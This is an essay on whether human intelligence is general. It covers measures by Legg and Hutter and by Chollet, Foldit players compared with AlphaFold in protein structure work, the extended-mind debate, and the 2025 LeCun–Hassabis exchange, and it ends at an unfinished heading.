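Nobody can compute the score. To confirm that a program is the shortest one for an environment, a person would have to know what every shorter program does. Some of those programs run forever, and no general method can identify all of them. AIXI, the theoretical agent with the highest possible score, is uncomputable for the same reason. Legg and Hutter suggested instead testing agents on a large random sample of environments, using a measure of complexity that accounts for running time.

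Legg and Hutter's formula also ignores how long an agent takes for each action. A person who could spend a billion years simulating a protein with a pencil would get full credit for the answer. Legg and Hutter defended leaving efficiency out by arguing that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, nobody would call it more intelligent than the human just because its brain was smaller.

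### Yudkowsky's missing senses

Legg and Hutter mentioned the human senses only briefly, but the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had already given them a central place in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002). He uses "sensory modality" to mean a sense organ, its data, and the layers of processing in the brain that turn the data into objects. Because of these layers, a tilted chess pawn still looks like the same pawn without the viewer having to reason about it, even though the signals from the eye have changed.

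This processing suits the surroundings in which humans evolved. Yudkowsky cites the psychologist Roger Shepard's explanation of why the eye has three types of colour receptor. Natural daylight varies along only three dimensions, so three types are just enough to keep an object looking the same colour at noon and at sunset. They are too few to tell all natural surfaces apart, because the light those surfaces reflect varies along five to seven dimensions.

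People have no such processing for computer programs. Programmers lack what Yudkowsky calls "a sensory modality for assembly language" (a notation close to the computer's own instructions), so they have to rely on abstract reasoning and on software that translates for them. He suggested that an artificial mind could have a built-in sense for code, which he called a "codic cortex". There are two quite different ways to program the Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the two before it. A mind with this sense might see immediately that both programs do the same thing, as a person recognises the tilted pawn. Yudkowsky thought such a mind might write programs better than people do, even if its general intelligence was fairly primitive.

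A mind with a similar sense for proteins could look at two sequences and see that they fold alike. The claim that people lack a sense for protein structure then means, more precisely, that they lack the processing that would turn a sequence's letters into a shape.

Yudkowsky used "general intelligence" for the human ability to learn, predict and control very general patterns in the world, although he also wrote that "humans are not good examples of minds-in-general". He thought the ability was weak in some ways, because people often have to reason slowly to work out what a suitable sense would show them at once. For example, they can reason about how vision works, but not fast enough to see by doing so.

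He also expected a sense for code to be specialised. If it could analyse every possible program equally well, he thought, its designers had probably made a mistake. Beyond the first layer of the eye, human vision works only on the orderly scenes found in the world and would be useless for random pixels. More senses would therefore let a mind do more things easily, but each new sense would have its own limits.

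### Armstrong's case against human generality

In 2014 Stuart Armstrong, who writes about AI risk, described humans as "very far from being general intelligences" in his post *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*. He argued that people can solve many problems presented in a format suited to human learning, but would be hopeless at predicting what a complicated, randomly chosen Turing machine would do. He thought they would probably score very low on the scale behind AIXI. He considered people with computers, and people in organisations, closer to being general.

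Two objections weaken the Turing machine example. Wei Dai pointed out in the comments that nothing with limited computing power can predict random Turing machines, so people are no worse at it than any other such system. The scale behind AIXI also gives almost no weight to a complicated machine picked at random. People might still score badly on that scale, but Legg and Hutter had said that only experiments could show this, and Armstrong didn't cite any.

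Armstrong also worried that generality might not be worth the effort of building. He imagined minds scored from 0 to 100 on social, spatial and scientific intelligence, and defined a mind's power as the product of the three scores. A mind that scores 10 on each has a power of 1,000, while a specialist that scores 100, 5 and 5 has a power of 2,500. If the two are equally hard to build, the specialist is the better choice. Armstrong made these numbers up, so they show only that a general mind could be the worse choice.

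Wei Dai replied that people have specialised in hundreds or thousands of fields, such as chemical engineering and programming, before evolution produced any species specialised for them. This needs explaining if building a general intelligence and letting it specialise is a bad way to get good at something. Armstrong agreed that people were successful, but said this might only mean that a little understanding and planning can achieve a lot, especially when each generation builds on what the last one learned. Armstrong was asking how people would do across all possible environments, while Wei Dai was asking about the work that people have found worth doing.

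### Chollet's measure of learning

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, the AI researcher François Chollet (2019) defined intelligence as the ability to learn new skills. He argued that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because a designer can produce any amount of skill with enough built-in knowledge or training data. A person who plays chess well must have learned to, and could probably have learned something else instead, whereas a chess program's skill may show only how intelligent its programmers were. This undercuts Goldfeder and colleagues' comparison of Carlsen with a chess program, since only Carlsen's skill is evidence of an ability to learn other things.

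Chollet's formula takes an average over a chosen range of tasks. With some details left out, the quantity it averages is

skill reached × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

Priors are the relevant knowledge that a system has before it starts, and experience is the relevant information it takes in while learning. Generalisation difficulty is high when practice helps little with the situations in the final test. If two systems reach the same skill at the same task, and one needed half as much prior knowledge and experience in total, that system's score is twice as high.

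Dubey and colleagues' small video game shows why the priors matter. People needed less than a thousandth as many actions as the learning program, but they already knew what keys and ladders were for. With meaningless pictures, their advantage fell to about 600 to one, though they still relied on other assumptions. No one knows how efficient people would look after a full correction, because no one can list everything people gain from evolution and childhood. Chollet also bases his quantities on the lengths of the shortest programs, so they are uncomputable for the same reason as Legg and Hutter's.

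The two measures would give opposite results for a vast table that holds the best action for every situation an agent could meet. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that their measure would rate it as extremely intelligent, because it counts only performance. On Chollet's measure it would score almost nothing, because all its skill was there from the start. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a discussion of Chollet's definition in the form of a dialogue, argues that learning efficiently is a sign of intelligence but probably isn't everything people mean by the word.

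Chollet thinks human intelligence is general only in a limited sense. He compares it with the human body, which can do things it didn't evolve to do, such as play the piano, but can't survive in most of the universe. The mind can likewise solve problems far from those it evolved to solve, but it too has limits. People are very good at puzzles about fitting flat shapes together, noticeably worse when the shapes are solid, and unable to solve them in four dimensions. Working out how a protein folds is partly a three-dimensional packing puzzle.

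The formula can be applied to any range of tasks, including protein-sequence tasks on which unaided people would score close to zero. But Chollet wanted to compare machines with people, so he chose tasks that people can do. His test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), consists of puzzles with coloured grids and assumes only knowledge close to what he believes people are born with. He presents it as a test of human-like general intelligence. So in practice he uses human scope as the standard, much as Newell and Simon did, although he doesn't claim that it is universal.

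### Separating generality from capability

If generality has limits, it comes in degrees. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) draws this conclusion from Chollet's definition and treats general intelligence as a scale. But a single score may not distinguish how much an agent can do from how evenly its ability is spread. In 2021 José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues separated the two in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*.

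*On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) describes the method. A researcher orders tasks by difficulty and plots the share the agent gets right at each level. The area under this curve measures how capable the agent is. Generality is 1 divided by the spread of the agent's results across the levels, so a smaller spread means a more general agent.

Suppose difficulty runs from 0 to 10, and at each level half the tasks are spatial and half are verbal. One agent solves every task up to level 5 and none above it. A specialist solves every spatial task and no verbal ones. Both solve half of all the tasks, so they are equally capable. The first agent's limit is level 5 for both types of task, so its limits have no spread and it is as general as possible. The specialist's limit is 10 for spatial tasks and 0 for verbal ones. These limits also average 5, but their standard deviation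 is 5, which gives a generality of 1/5.

This calculation measures the spread of the agent's limits. The formula that Dhar and colleagues print measures the spread of its successes, which also grows as an agent becomes more capable. Under their formula, an agent that solved everything up to level 10 would count as less general than one that solved everything up to level 5, which defeats the purpose of separating generality from capability.

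If the calculation does separate generality from capability, a person's failure to compute a protein's shape counts against human generality only if people succeed at other tasks of the same difficulty. The task may be harder than anything people can do unaided, in which case the failure shows a limit on their capability.

Whether humans look general depends on how researchers measure difficulty. Dhar and colleagues link it to the resources a task requires. Multiplying two ten-digit numbers takes a computer very few steps, but most people can't do it in their heads. Recognising a friend in a crowd takes far more computation, and people do it without effort. If difficulty is measured in computing steps, people fail at some easy tasks and succeed at some hard ones, so their generality looks low.

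Researchers could instead define a task's difficulty as the share of people who fail at it. Multiplication would then count as hard and recognising a friend as easy, and people would look much more general. This scale is easier to construct because it only requires testing people. But everyone fails to work out a protein's structure in their head, so that task would always get the highest difficulty rating and could never count against human generality.

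## Foldit players and AlphaFold, 2008 to 2026

In the 2000s David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington needed more computers to run Rosetta, its structure prediction program, than it had room for. It asked volunteers to run the program at home, where a screensaver showed each protein folding. Baker said in an interview that some volunteers wrote in to say the computer was doing a bad job and they could do better (Zhao and Wang, 2020, *Protein designer David Baker*). In 2008 his group and the university's game researchers released Foldit, a game that let volunteers try folding proteins themselves.

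### A protein that people can drag

A Foldit puzzle usually starts with a protein in a partly wrong shape. The player can pull the chain with the mouse, rotate a helix, tie two parts together with a virtual rubber band, or freeze a part that already looks right. Other tools are automatic. "Shake" searches for a better arrangement of the side chains, "wiggle" adjusts the protein in many small steps, and "rebuild" swaps in fragments of known structures.

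The score is Rosetta's estimate of the protein's energy with the sign reversed:

score = −(w₁E₁ + w₂E₂ + w₃E₃ + …)

Each E measures one feature of the shape, such as atoms that are too close together, hydrogen bonds, or water-repellent amino acids exposed to water. Each w sets how much that feature counts. Proteins generally settle into the shape with the lowest energy, so a high score suggests a shape is right. Nobody has to know the correct structure to calculate the score.

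The designers also replaced many technical terms with everyday ones and marked trouble spots on the screen. Colours separate the side chains that repel water from those that attract it, and a yellow blob marks a water-repellent side chain on the outside of the protein. Dubey and colleagues found that people play badly when things that behave alike don't look alike. Foldit makes similar side chains look alike, so a player can see that the marked one belongs in the middle without knowing any chemistry.

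The puzzles are still hard, because the way to a better shape often leads through worse ones. If two strands are in the wrong order, for example, the player has to pull the protein apart before they can change places. A random search program can make such moves too, but it usually accepts a change that raises the energy by ΔE only with probability

e^(−ΔE/T)

where T is a setting that controls how adventurous the search is. If T is 1, the program accepts a rise of 1 unit 37% of the time, and a rise of 10 units about once in 22,000 attempts.

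*Predicting protein structures with a multiplayer online game* (Cooper, Khatib, Treuille and colleagues, 2010) compared players with Rosetta on ten proteins whose structures were not yet public. Both sides began from the same models. The researchers measured how far each side's best-scoring model was from the experimental structure. The players did better on five proteins and about equally well on three. Rosetta came closer on the other two, but its models were still basically wrong.

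The players beat Rosetta most clearly on a puzzle whose starting model had two strands in the wrong order. That model was about 4.3 ångströms from the true structure. The players' best-scoring model was 1.4 ångströms away, and Rosetta's was 4.5. Rosetta had tried some partly swapped shapes but dropped them because their energy was high. Only 8% of players managed the swap. The top player accepted bad scores while moving the strand, apparently because they could see where it would end up.

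Both sides used the same energy model, so this is fairly good evidence that human judgement added something. But the study compared the best of more than 57,000 contributors with one automatic procedure. Players were also much better at seeing what was wrong with a nearly folded protein than at folding one from a straight chain, which is closer to what the forum commenter had asked about.

### Players with experimental data

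Foldit's best-known success came in 2011, with an enzyme from a virus that causes AIDS in monkeys. Crystallographers had good crystals of the enzyme but had failed for over a decade to find the missing phases. One way to find them is to place a rough model of the protein in the crystal and calculate the phases its atoms would produce. This works only if the model is fairly accurate, and every available model had failed.

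Khatib, DiMaio and colleagues gave Foldit players three weeks to improve ten versions of a model from nuclear magnetic resonance (*Crystal structure of a monomeric retroviral protease solved by protein folding game players*, 2011). A player called spvincent corrected the strands, then a teammate, grabhorn, improved the packing in the core, and another, mimi, tucked in a loose loop. Mimi's model was accurate enough to give usable phases. Within hours, standard software showed that the solution was almost certainly right, and the crystallographers finished the structure a few days later.

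Other people had already supplied a rough shape and the X-ray measurements, so the players didn't work the shape out from the sequence. They added the correction that every automatic method had missed. Khatib and colleagues also report that in the 2010 round of CASP, the blind prediction contest, players did worse than the best programs when a related structure was available as a template. When there was no template, players started from Rosetta's models, which already scored so well that almost any change made the score worse. They still produced the best model of any group for one of these proteins, by choosing a model that Rosetta had ranked fourth and moving the helix at its end.

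In *Determining crystal structures through crowdsourcing and coursework*, Horowitz, Koepnick and colleagues (2016) compared 469 Foldit players with two trained crystallographers, 61 undergraduates and two programs. Each received the sequence of a yeast protein and a map of its electron density, and had to fit the atoms to the map. The most accurate model came from a team of players, one of whom made most of the moves while the others refined the details. Their model had the fewest clashing atoms and fitted the X-ray data marginally better than the crystallographers' models.

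This result depends on a correction the researchers made afterwards. Foldit forced players to place every amino acid, including loose ones that barely show up in the map, so the researchers deleted whatever the better crystallographer had left out. The players also had a software advantage, because Rosetta's energy model covers more physical forces than the program the crystallographers and students used. Horowitz and colleagues suggest that experts might do better with it too. The contest therefore shows that players with Foldit can match experts with standard software, but not how much of that was due to the players' own skill.

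*Building de novo cryo-electron microscopy structures collaboratively with citizen scientists* (Khatib, Desfosses and colleagues, 2019) gives a better idea of how much players depended on data. It describes two proteins from the 2018 round of CASP that players attempted twice. With only computer-generated models to start from, they couldn't get close to the true fold. Players reached it after the researchers added a map from an electron microscope. On four other proteins with maps, players finished in under 48 hours, and their models were close in quality to an expert's.

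Petrides and colleagues asked players to repair 58 published structures of poor quality. They then ran the original and the players' best version of each through the same automatic clean-up program. Starting from the players' version gave better overall quality in 43 cases and worse in 13. The quality measure counts problems like clashing atoms and strained angles, which Foldit's score also penalizes. The fit to the X-ray data changed significantly in only eight cases, four for the better and four for the worse. So the players made most of these structures more physically plausible, but there is no clear sign that they brought them closer to the measurements.

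### Skill, scripts and the score

Players can save a series of moves as a script, which Foldit calls a recipe, and share it. *Algorithm discovery by protein folding game players* (2011) reports that players wrote over 5,400 recipes in the first year, many by altering or combining other people's. Two became dominant, and both closely resembled an algorithm that scientists had developed over the same period but not yet published. In Petrides and colleagues' study, some of the top solutions came entirely from scripts and automatic tools.

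Leaving a script to run overnight takes no spatial skill, but players had to write the scripts and notice which ones worked. This suggests that part of what people contributed to Foldit was inventing search methods, which is a more general ability than spatial skill. It also means that software could take over that part once players had written the methods down.

People had more to contribute to designing new proteins. In *De novo protein design by citizen scientists*, Koepnick, Flatten and colleagues (2019) gave players a straight chain of 60 to 100 identical amino acids and a week to choose both a shape and a sequence that would fold into it. Players who had struggled to predict a structure from a straight chain could succeed at this task, presumably because it has a vast number of right answers instead of one.

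At first the players mostly found ways to exploit the score. Their early top-scoring designs were long, straight helices with no core, which had very low energy but nothing to hold them in one shape. The researchers added rules against this, and 6 of the next 12 designs they made in the laboratory folded properly. When they asked for more varied shapes, only 4 of 37 folded. The players had found strained chain shapes that Rosetta scored too generously. Scientists had missed this fault in the scoring because they usually built proteins from pieces of natural ones, where such strain is rare. After the researchers corrected the energy model and improved the tools, 46 of 97 designs folded.

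Of the 146 designs, 56 worked. They came from 36 players and included 20 different folds, one of them unknown in nature. The researchers determined the structures of four, which differed from the players' models by 0.9 to 1.7 ångströms. Koepnick and Haydon (2019), in *Protein design by citizen scientists*, say that players don't need to know the details of molecular interactions because these are built into the game. That seems fair, since the software scored shapes, handled the small adjustments and made the problem visible, while the players decided what to try and when to accept a bad score.

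### How AlphaFold 2 gets from letters to coordinates

DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicts protein structures without human players. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes how it works. A user enters a protein's sequence as a line of letters. Software searches databases of billions of other sequences for proteins that probably share an ancestor with it, then lines up the sequences so that matching positions fall in the same column. AlphaFold 2 can also use the structure of a related protein if it is known.

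*Starting at Go* (2023) explains that the related sequences help because amino acids that touch tend to change together during evolution. Suppose there are 1,000 related sequences, and positions 12 and 80 each hold a bulky amino acid in half of them. If the two positions varied independently, about 250 sequences should have bulky amino acids at both. If hardly any do, the two positions probably press together in a space with room for only one bulky amino acid. Shared ancestry can produce similar patterns by accident, so a single pair is weak evidence, but hundreds of pairs together can greatly narrow the possible shapes.

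AlphaFold 2 uses two tables. One has a row for each related sequence and a column for each position. The other has an entry for every pair of positions, so a chain of 100 amino acids has 10,000 entries. The tables pass through 48 blocks of calculation, and each block uses one table to update the other.

Many of the updates use attention, a method that language models also rely on. In simplified form, it is a weighted average:

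new value at i = sum over all j of w(i, j) × v(j)

Here v(j) is the information at position j, and w(i, j) is its weight for position i. For each position i, the weights add up to 1, and the network calculates them separately for each protein. The weight of position 80 for position 12 can therefore be large, even if the weight of neighbouring position 13 is close to zero.

The table of pairs also has to describe something that can exist in space. If A is 5 ångströms from B and B is 5 from C, then A can't be more than 10 from C. The designers built in an inductive bias toward such tables by arranging the updates in triangles, so that the entries for A–B and B–C help correct the one for A–C.

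The last stage turns the tables into coordinates. It treats each amino acid as a separate rigid piece and starts with all of them at the same point, facing the same way. It then moves and rotates the pieces over several rounds and works out the angles of the side chains. The whole network runs several times, with each run using the previous result as input. AlphaFold 2 also gives each amino acid a confidence score, which is usually a good guide to the accuracy of its position.

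To train the network to do this, the researchers gave it sequences whose structures people had already measured, compared its predicted positions with the measured ones, and adjusted it to reduce the error. The main training took about 11 days on 128 processor cores. They also used an early version to predict about 350,000 structures, then trained the final version on the more confident of these predictions.

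AlphaFold 2 has no sense organ for proteins either. It was trained on amino-acid sequences that people had read from genes and atomic coordinates they had worked out from crystals and other experiments.

AlphaFold usually uses related sequences as well as the protein's own. Jumper and colleagues report that accuracy falls substantially when there are fewer than about 30 of them. In 2021 Foldit added a shortened version of AlphaFold that skips the search for related sequences. When players complained that it got natural proteins badly wrong, bkoep replied in *The AlphaFold prediction tool in Foldit* that the missing search was the reason. It still did well on proteins that players had designed. Meta's ESMFold, published in 2023, replaces the search with a language model that learned patterns from millions of protein sequences. It is faster than AlphaFold 2 but generally less accurate.

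### The 2020 contest

AlphaFold 2 won the 2020 round of CASP by a wide margin. *Applying and improving AlphaFold at CASP14* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports a median GDT_TS of 92.4 out of 100. A score of about 90 is comparable with an experimental structure, and AlphaFold 2 scored above 90 on 58 of the 92 protein parts. In the hardest category, where there was no template, DeepMind (2020) reported a median of 87.0. AlphaFold 2's median error was 0.96 ångströms, compared with 2.8 for the next best method, with the worst-placed 5% of each chain left out. Baker's group came second overall.

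DeepMind had entered AlphaFold 2 in the "human" category, which allows people to intervene, and its team did so a few times. One intervention involved a protein that pumps substances out of a cell by switching between two shapes, one open to the inside and one open to the outside. AlphaFold 2's first five predictions all had the same shape. The researchers got the other shape by removing most of the related sequences and supplying templates in the shape they wanted. They later improved the automatic version until it did as well without help.

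The comparison with Foldit players is indirect because the game had already shifted its focus from prediction to fitting maps and designing proteins. After the contest, a member of Foldit's staff, beta_helix, explained this shift to players in *DeepMind CASP results* and added that Hassabis had named Foldit as an inspiration for AlphaFold. AlphaFold 2 is still clearly far ahead of the players. Those in the virus project took up to three weeks to improve an existing model of 114 amino acids, while AlphaFold 2 takes about a minute to predict a structure of 384 once it has the related sequences. The virus puzzle would not be a fair test of AlphaFold 2, because the solution has been in the Protein Data Bank since 2011 and DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 on that archive.

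AlphaFold was also useful for judging designs. In bkoep's comparison of 22 designed proteins with known structures, its predictions were usually more accurate than the designers' own models. Rejecting every Foldit design with an AlphaFold confidence below 80% would have kept 50 of the 56 successes and raised the success rate from 38% to over 60%. By 2021 most new science puzzles in Foldit had fewer than 100 active players. The forum reply that Foldit does much worse than AI is right about prediction, but Petrides and colleagues' results suggest that in 2025 players could still help with poor experimental models.

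### What is still unsolved

In CASP's *Artificial intelligence solution to a 50-year-old science challenge could ‘revolutionise’ medical research* (2020), the organiser Andriy Kryshtafovych described the problem as "largely solved for single proteins". Most proteins work in groups or with other molecules. AlphaFold 3, which Google DeepMind announced in 2024, extended prediction to proteins combined with molecules such as DNA.

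AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's final shape but doesn't explain how the chain reaches it. The program improves its prediction gradually, but the intermediate shapes aren't stages of folding. It starts with every amino acid in the same place and lets the links of the chain break along the way, which no real protein can do.

Flexible proteins are hard to predict for a different reason. Some have long stretches that never settle into a fixed shape, so there is no single correct set of coordinates to predict. Others, like the pump in the 2020 contest, need more than one shape to function. AlphaFold 2 learned to produce whichever shape was most likely to appear in the Protein Data Bank. A 2024 magazine article, *How AI Revolutionized Protein Science, but Didn't End It*, says that such tools can't simulate how proteins change over time or how they behave inside a cell. BioEmu, a program that Microsoft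 researchers described in 2025, partly addresses this by generating a range of the shapes a protein can take, though not the path from one to another.

Kendrew had expected crystallographers to go out of business once prediction worked, but they haven't. *AI revolutions in biology* (Perrakis and Sixma, 2021) argues that experiments are still essential for finding out how proteins work and interact. Crystallographers also use AlphaFold's predictions to recover missing phases, as they did with mimi's model in 2011.

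General-purpose AI models can now run these programs. In 2025 Kyle Swanson, James Zou and colleagues described a team of AI agents, all based on a general language model, that designed small antibody fragments against the virus that causes Covid-19. The agents chose to use Rosetta, a protein language model and a version of AlphaFold, and did not try to calculate atomic positions themselves. The 2026 study of general-purpose models that read protein sequences is weak evidence that such a model could replace specialised programs, because it didn't compare the two.

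A language model that calls AlphaFold is in much the same position as a biochemist who uses it. If a person who relies on a specialist program doesn't count as handling protein structure, neither should a general-purpose AI that relies on one.

### Who solved it

Hassabis and John Jumper of Google DeepMind shared half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for protein structure prediction, and Baker received the other half for protein design. Nobel committees don't give prizes to programs, so the award doesn't settle how much credit should go to AlphaFold.

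The case for crediting people is that they supplied almost everything AlphaFold 2 started with. Experimenters had determined the structures of around 100,000 different proteins, often spending months or years on each. Other scientists had collected the sequences, founded the archive and run the contest that showed which methods worked. Kryshtafovych called the result "a triumph for team science" as well as a win for DeepMind.

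AlphaFold still did more of the work than Kendrew's computer, EDSAC, had done. EDSAC added up ripples by a formula that the crystallographers knew, and they could have done any small part of the sum by hand. DeepMind's researchers knew how to train a network, but they could not have written down the pattern that connects sequences to shapes. The network learned it during training, and it is now spread across millions of numbers that nobody can read as a theory. It seems wrong to say that people worked out the pattern, even though they built the network.

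"People with a machine" is the obvious compromise, and an argument by the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers would give a principled reason to accept it. *The Extended Mind* (1998) proposes that a mind can include things outside the head. One of its examples is the video game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Imagining a shape rotated by 90 degrees takes about a second. Rotating it on the screen with a button takes about a third of that, including the time to choose the button, so players often use the screen to find out whether a shape fits. Clark and Chalmers argue that a process that would count as thinking if it happened in the head should also count when part of it happens outside.

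Foldit fits this description well. A player drags a strand, sees the score fall, runs "wiggle" to settle the atoms, and drags again. The player works out the answer by manipulating the protein, rather than working it out first and using the computer to record it. Some experimental evidence supports the idea that handling objects is part of solving spatial problems. *Design of embodied interfaces for engaging spatial cognition* (Clifton, Chang and colleagues, 2016) describes a study in which people solved a jigsaw faster and made more trial moves with physical pieces than on a touch screen.

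AlphaFold fits less well, because using it is more like asking an expert than like remembering. Clark and Chalmers's main example is Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes down what he learns in a notebook and looks it up when he needs it. They argue that the notebook holds Otto's beliefs as other people's memories hold theirs, because it is always with him, he can consult it easily, he trusts it without question, and he accepted what it says when he wrote it down. They weren't sure the last condition was necessary. A biochemist may have AlphaFold within easy reach, but a careful one checks the confidence scores before trusting a prediction, and never believed the prediction before the program produced it.

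Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa reject even the case of Otto, arguing that being connected to a thinking process is not the same as being part of it. A mathematician may need a pencil to do a sum, but that doesn't mean the pencil does any of the thinking. Robert Rupert argued in 2004 that people depend heavily on tools, but that psychologists still need to study the person who puts one tool down and picks up another. Rupert's objection matters more here, because a person is supposed to carry general intelligence from one task to the next. After logging out of Foldit, spvincent can still cook dinner or learn a language, but can no longer correct a virus enzyme.

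Even if Clark and Chalmers are right, their view doesn't clearly favor people over machines. If a player and Foldit can form one mind, perhaps a biochemist and some future, more trusted AlphaFold can too. People could then predict protein structures, but the human and the machine would no longer be separate sides to compare.

The abilities of one person and those of a civilisation are simpler to consider separately. One person with no tools can't work out a protein's shape from its sequence. With Foldit, some people can repair a rough shape, and a few can design a new protein. A civilisation can measure thousands of structures and build a program to predict the rest, although no member of it understands every step. Our civilisation made AlphaFold 2, so the program can't be evidence that our civilisation is unable to work out protein structures.

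A comparison with AlphaFold 2 can be evidence about individuals, but only if it is fair. An unaided person may have seen few protein structures or none, while AlphaFold 2 was trained on the results of decades of other people's experiments. Before training, the same network would have produced nonsense. A better comparison would be with a biochemist who has spent a career studying the same structures. Such a person knows a great deal that AlphaFold 2 doesn't provide, including what the protein is for and which experiment to do next. But the Protein Data Bank has been open since 1971, and there is no record of anyone learning from it how to look at a new sequence and say where the atoms go.

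## LeCun, Hassabis and the claim that human intelligence is specialised, 2019 to 2026

Yann LeCun has argued since at least 2019 that human intelligence is very specialised, and that it looks general only to the people who have it. If he is right, it is no surprise that nobody has learned to read a protein's shape from its sequence. LeCun is best known for convolutional networks, the kind of neural network that first made computers good at recognising images. In a 2019 interview with Lex Fridman, part of which appears in AI Podcast's *Yann LeCun*, he said that he disliked the term AGI because it implies that human intelligence is general. He then offered what he called a "quasi-mathematical demonstration" that it isn't.

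### The scrambled optic nerve

About a million nerve fibres run from each eye to the brain through the optic nerve. LeCun asked Fridman to imagine cutting one optic nerve and inserting a device that reconnects its fibres in a random but fixed order. Every signal would still reach the brain, but nearly all of them would arrive in the wrong place. LeCun said the person would never learn to see as well as other people, even if the operation took place in infancy.

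His reason is that cells in the visual cortex connect mostly to nearby cells. With a normal nerve, neighbouring cells receive signals from neighbouring points in the scene, so the brain can find the edge of a table by comparing those signals. After the operation, signals from the two sides of the edge would reach distant cells with no connection between them. Convolutional networks are similar in that each unit in the first layer receives input from only a small patch of the image. This design is an inductive bias, an assumption built in before learning that things near each other belong together, and LeCun counts it as specialisation.

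Nobody has tried the operation. The closest experiment is the one on the rewired ferrets, but their nerve fibres kept their spatial order. LeCun is probably right that the person would see much worse, but it is hard to say by how much, because the brain has some long connections as well as short ones.

The original order could still be recovered from the signals. Neighbouring points in a scene usually have similar brightness, so the fibres that carry them tend to be active together, wherever they end up. Someone could record all the fibres for a while, measure how often each of the 500 billion or so pairs agreed, and use the results to design a second device that put the fibres back in order. A brain with mostly local connections can't make most of those comparisons, but a computer can, so people might be able to solve the problem with tools even though a person's brain couldn't solve it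 alone.

A protein sequence is a little like the scrambled nerve. Amino acids that touch in the folded protein may be far apart in the line of letters, so a reader who looks for patterns among neighbouring letters is often comparing the wrong ones. AlphaFold 2 lets any position in the chain affect any other, and it infers which positions are close together partly from which ones changed together during evolution. This is much like sorting nerve fibres by which ones are active together. The human brain does something similar effortlessly for sights and sounds, but not for letters that stand for amino acids. This seems a better explanation of why people can't read protein shapes than the lack of a sense organ, since AlphaFold 2 doesn't have one either.

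### Counting the tasks an eye could face

LeCun next asked how many visual tasks there could be. For simplicity, he treated each fibre as either active or inactive, so that the eye sends the brain a string of a million bits. The simplest kind of task is to answer a yes-or-no question about each picture, such as whether it contains a cat.

With three fibres, the eye could send eight different pictures, and the possible tasks would be the 256 (2^8) yes-or-no rules from the No Free Lunch example. With n fibres there are 2^n pictures and 2^(2^n) tasks.

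A million fibres therefore give 2^(2^1,000,000) possible tasks. In the interview, LeCun correctly said that there were 2^1,000,000 pictures, but then gave the same number for the tasks. With three fibres, the same mistake would give eight tasks instead of 256. He said that the brain could manage only a tiny fraction of the possible tasks, and that people are therefore "ridiculously specialized".

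### Molecules that nobody follows

Fridman replied that the brain still seems impressively good at adjusting to things. LeCun said it seems that way because people can't imagine tasks outside their comprehension, and gave the example of a gas.

A litre of air contains about 2.5 × 10^22 molecules. A full description would give the position and velocity of each one, which takes six numbers per molecule, or 1.5 × 10^23 in all. People make do with a handful, such as the pressure P, the volume V and the temperature T, which for an ideal gas obey the law

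PV = nRT

where n is the amount of gas and R is a constant. Physicists use the word entropy for what this description leaves out. LeCun suggested that the molecules might be moving in a strongly patterned way that people are "not wired to perceive".

Hidden patterns of this sort exist. When a gas spreads out from one corner of a box, its molecules soon look randomly scattered. But if every molecule reversed its direction at the same instant, they would all return to the corner, so their exact motions still contain information about where they started. In 1950 the physicist Erwin Hahn found a similar hidden pattern in atomic nuclei in a magnetic field. A pulse of radio waves made the nuclei give off a signal together, and the signal died away as they fell out of step. A second pulse brought many of them back into step, and the signal returned. People discovered this effect even though human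 senses can't detect it, and hospital MRI scanners now use it.

Ignoring the molecules is less clearly a weakness. In *Learning Abstractions*, LeCun and Manyika (2026) discuss the same gas law, and this time LeCun uses it as an example of good thinking. Nobody can measure every molecule, so scientists look for a description that drops what they can't predict and keeps what they can. LeCun says this kind of simplification is at the root of science and, he would argue, of intelligence. A much more capable mind would presumably also check a tyre by its pressure rather than by its molecules. Proteins are a better example of a human limit because the details people can't work out in their heads are the ones a drug designer needs.

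### The exchange of December 2025

LeCun kept making the argument in talks. Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* quotes him at an event in Paris calling AGI "kind of a misnomer" and proposing "advanced machine intelligence" instead. The argument became a public quarrel after he appeared on *EP20* of the podcast The Information Bottleneck on 15 December 2025.

The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* quotes LeCun's main remarks. He said there is no such thing as general intelligence, and the concept "makes absolutely no sense" because people use it to mean human-level intelligence, which is specialised. He called people's belief that they are general "simply an illusion". His example was chess, at which he said "we suck" because people lack the speed and memory to explore the tree of possible moves.

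A rough calculation illustrates his point. If each chess position allows about 30 moves, looking six moves ahead, counting both players' moves, means checking 30^6, or 729 million, positions. This would take a little over a minute for a computer that checks ten million positions a second, and 23 years for a person who checks one a second. Good players and good programs both skip most of these positions, but a program has time to check many more of them.

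This is a real processing limit, though chess may be an unfair sample of what people can do. People tend to give up games they can play perfectly. Adults rarely play noughts and crosses, for example, because two careful players always draw. A game that survives for centuries is likely to be hard for people, so chess has lasted partly because people are weak at it.

Demis Hassabis replied on X later that month. He wrote that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepted the practical lesson of No Free Lunch, that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in the kind of problem it is learning. But he argued that, in theory, a general system's architecture can learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data, and that human brains and large AI models are "approximate Turing Machines" in this sense.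 Elon Musk posted that Hassabis was right.

Hassabis also used the chess example to argue that human intelligence is general. Magnus Carlsen can't play perfectly, because he has limited memory and time to choose a move. But Hassabis found it amazing that people had invented chess at all, along with science and the Boeing 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

In his reply, LeCun conceded that a properly trained person with unlimited pens and paper is Turing-complete, meaning able to carry out any computation a Turing machine can. He said this mattered little in practice, because a person would be hopelessly inefficient at most problems, and real people have limited time and memory. He then returned to his optic nerve argument, corrected the count of tasks, and estimated how much the brain can hold.

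### What the count proves

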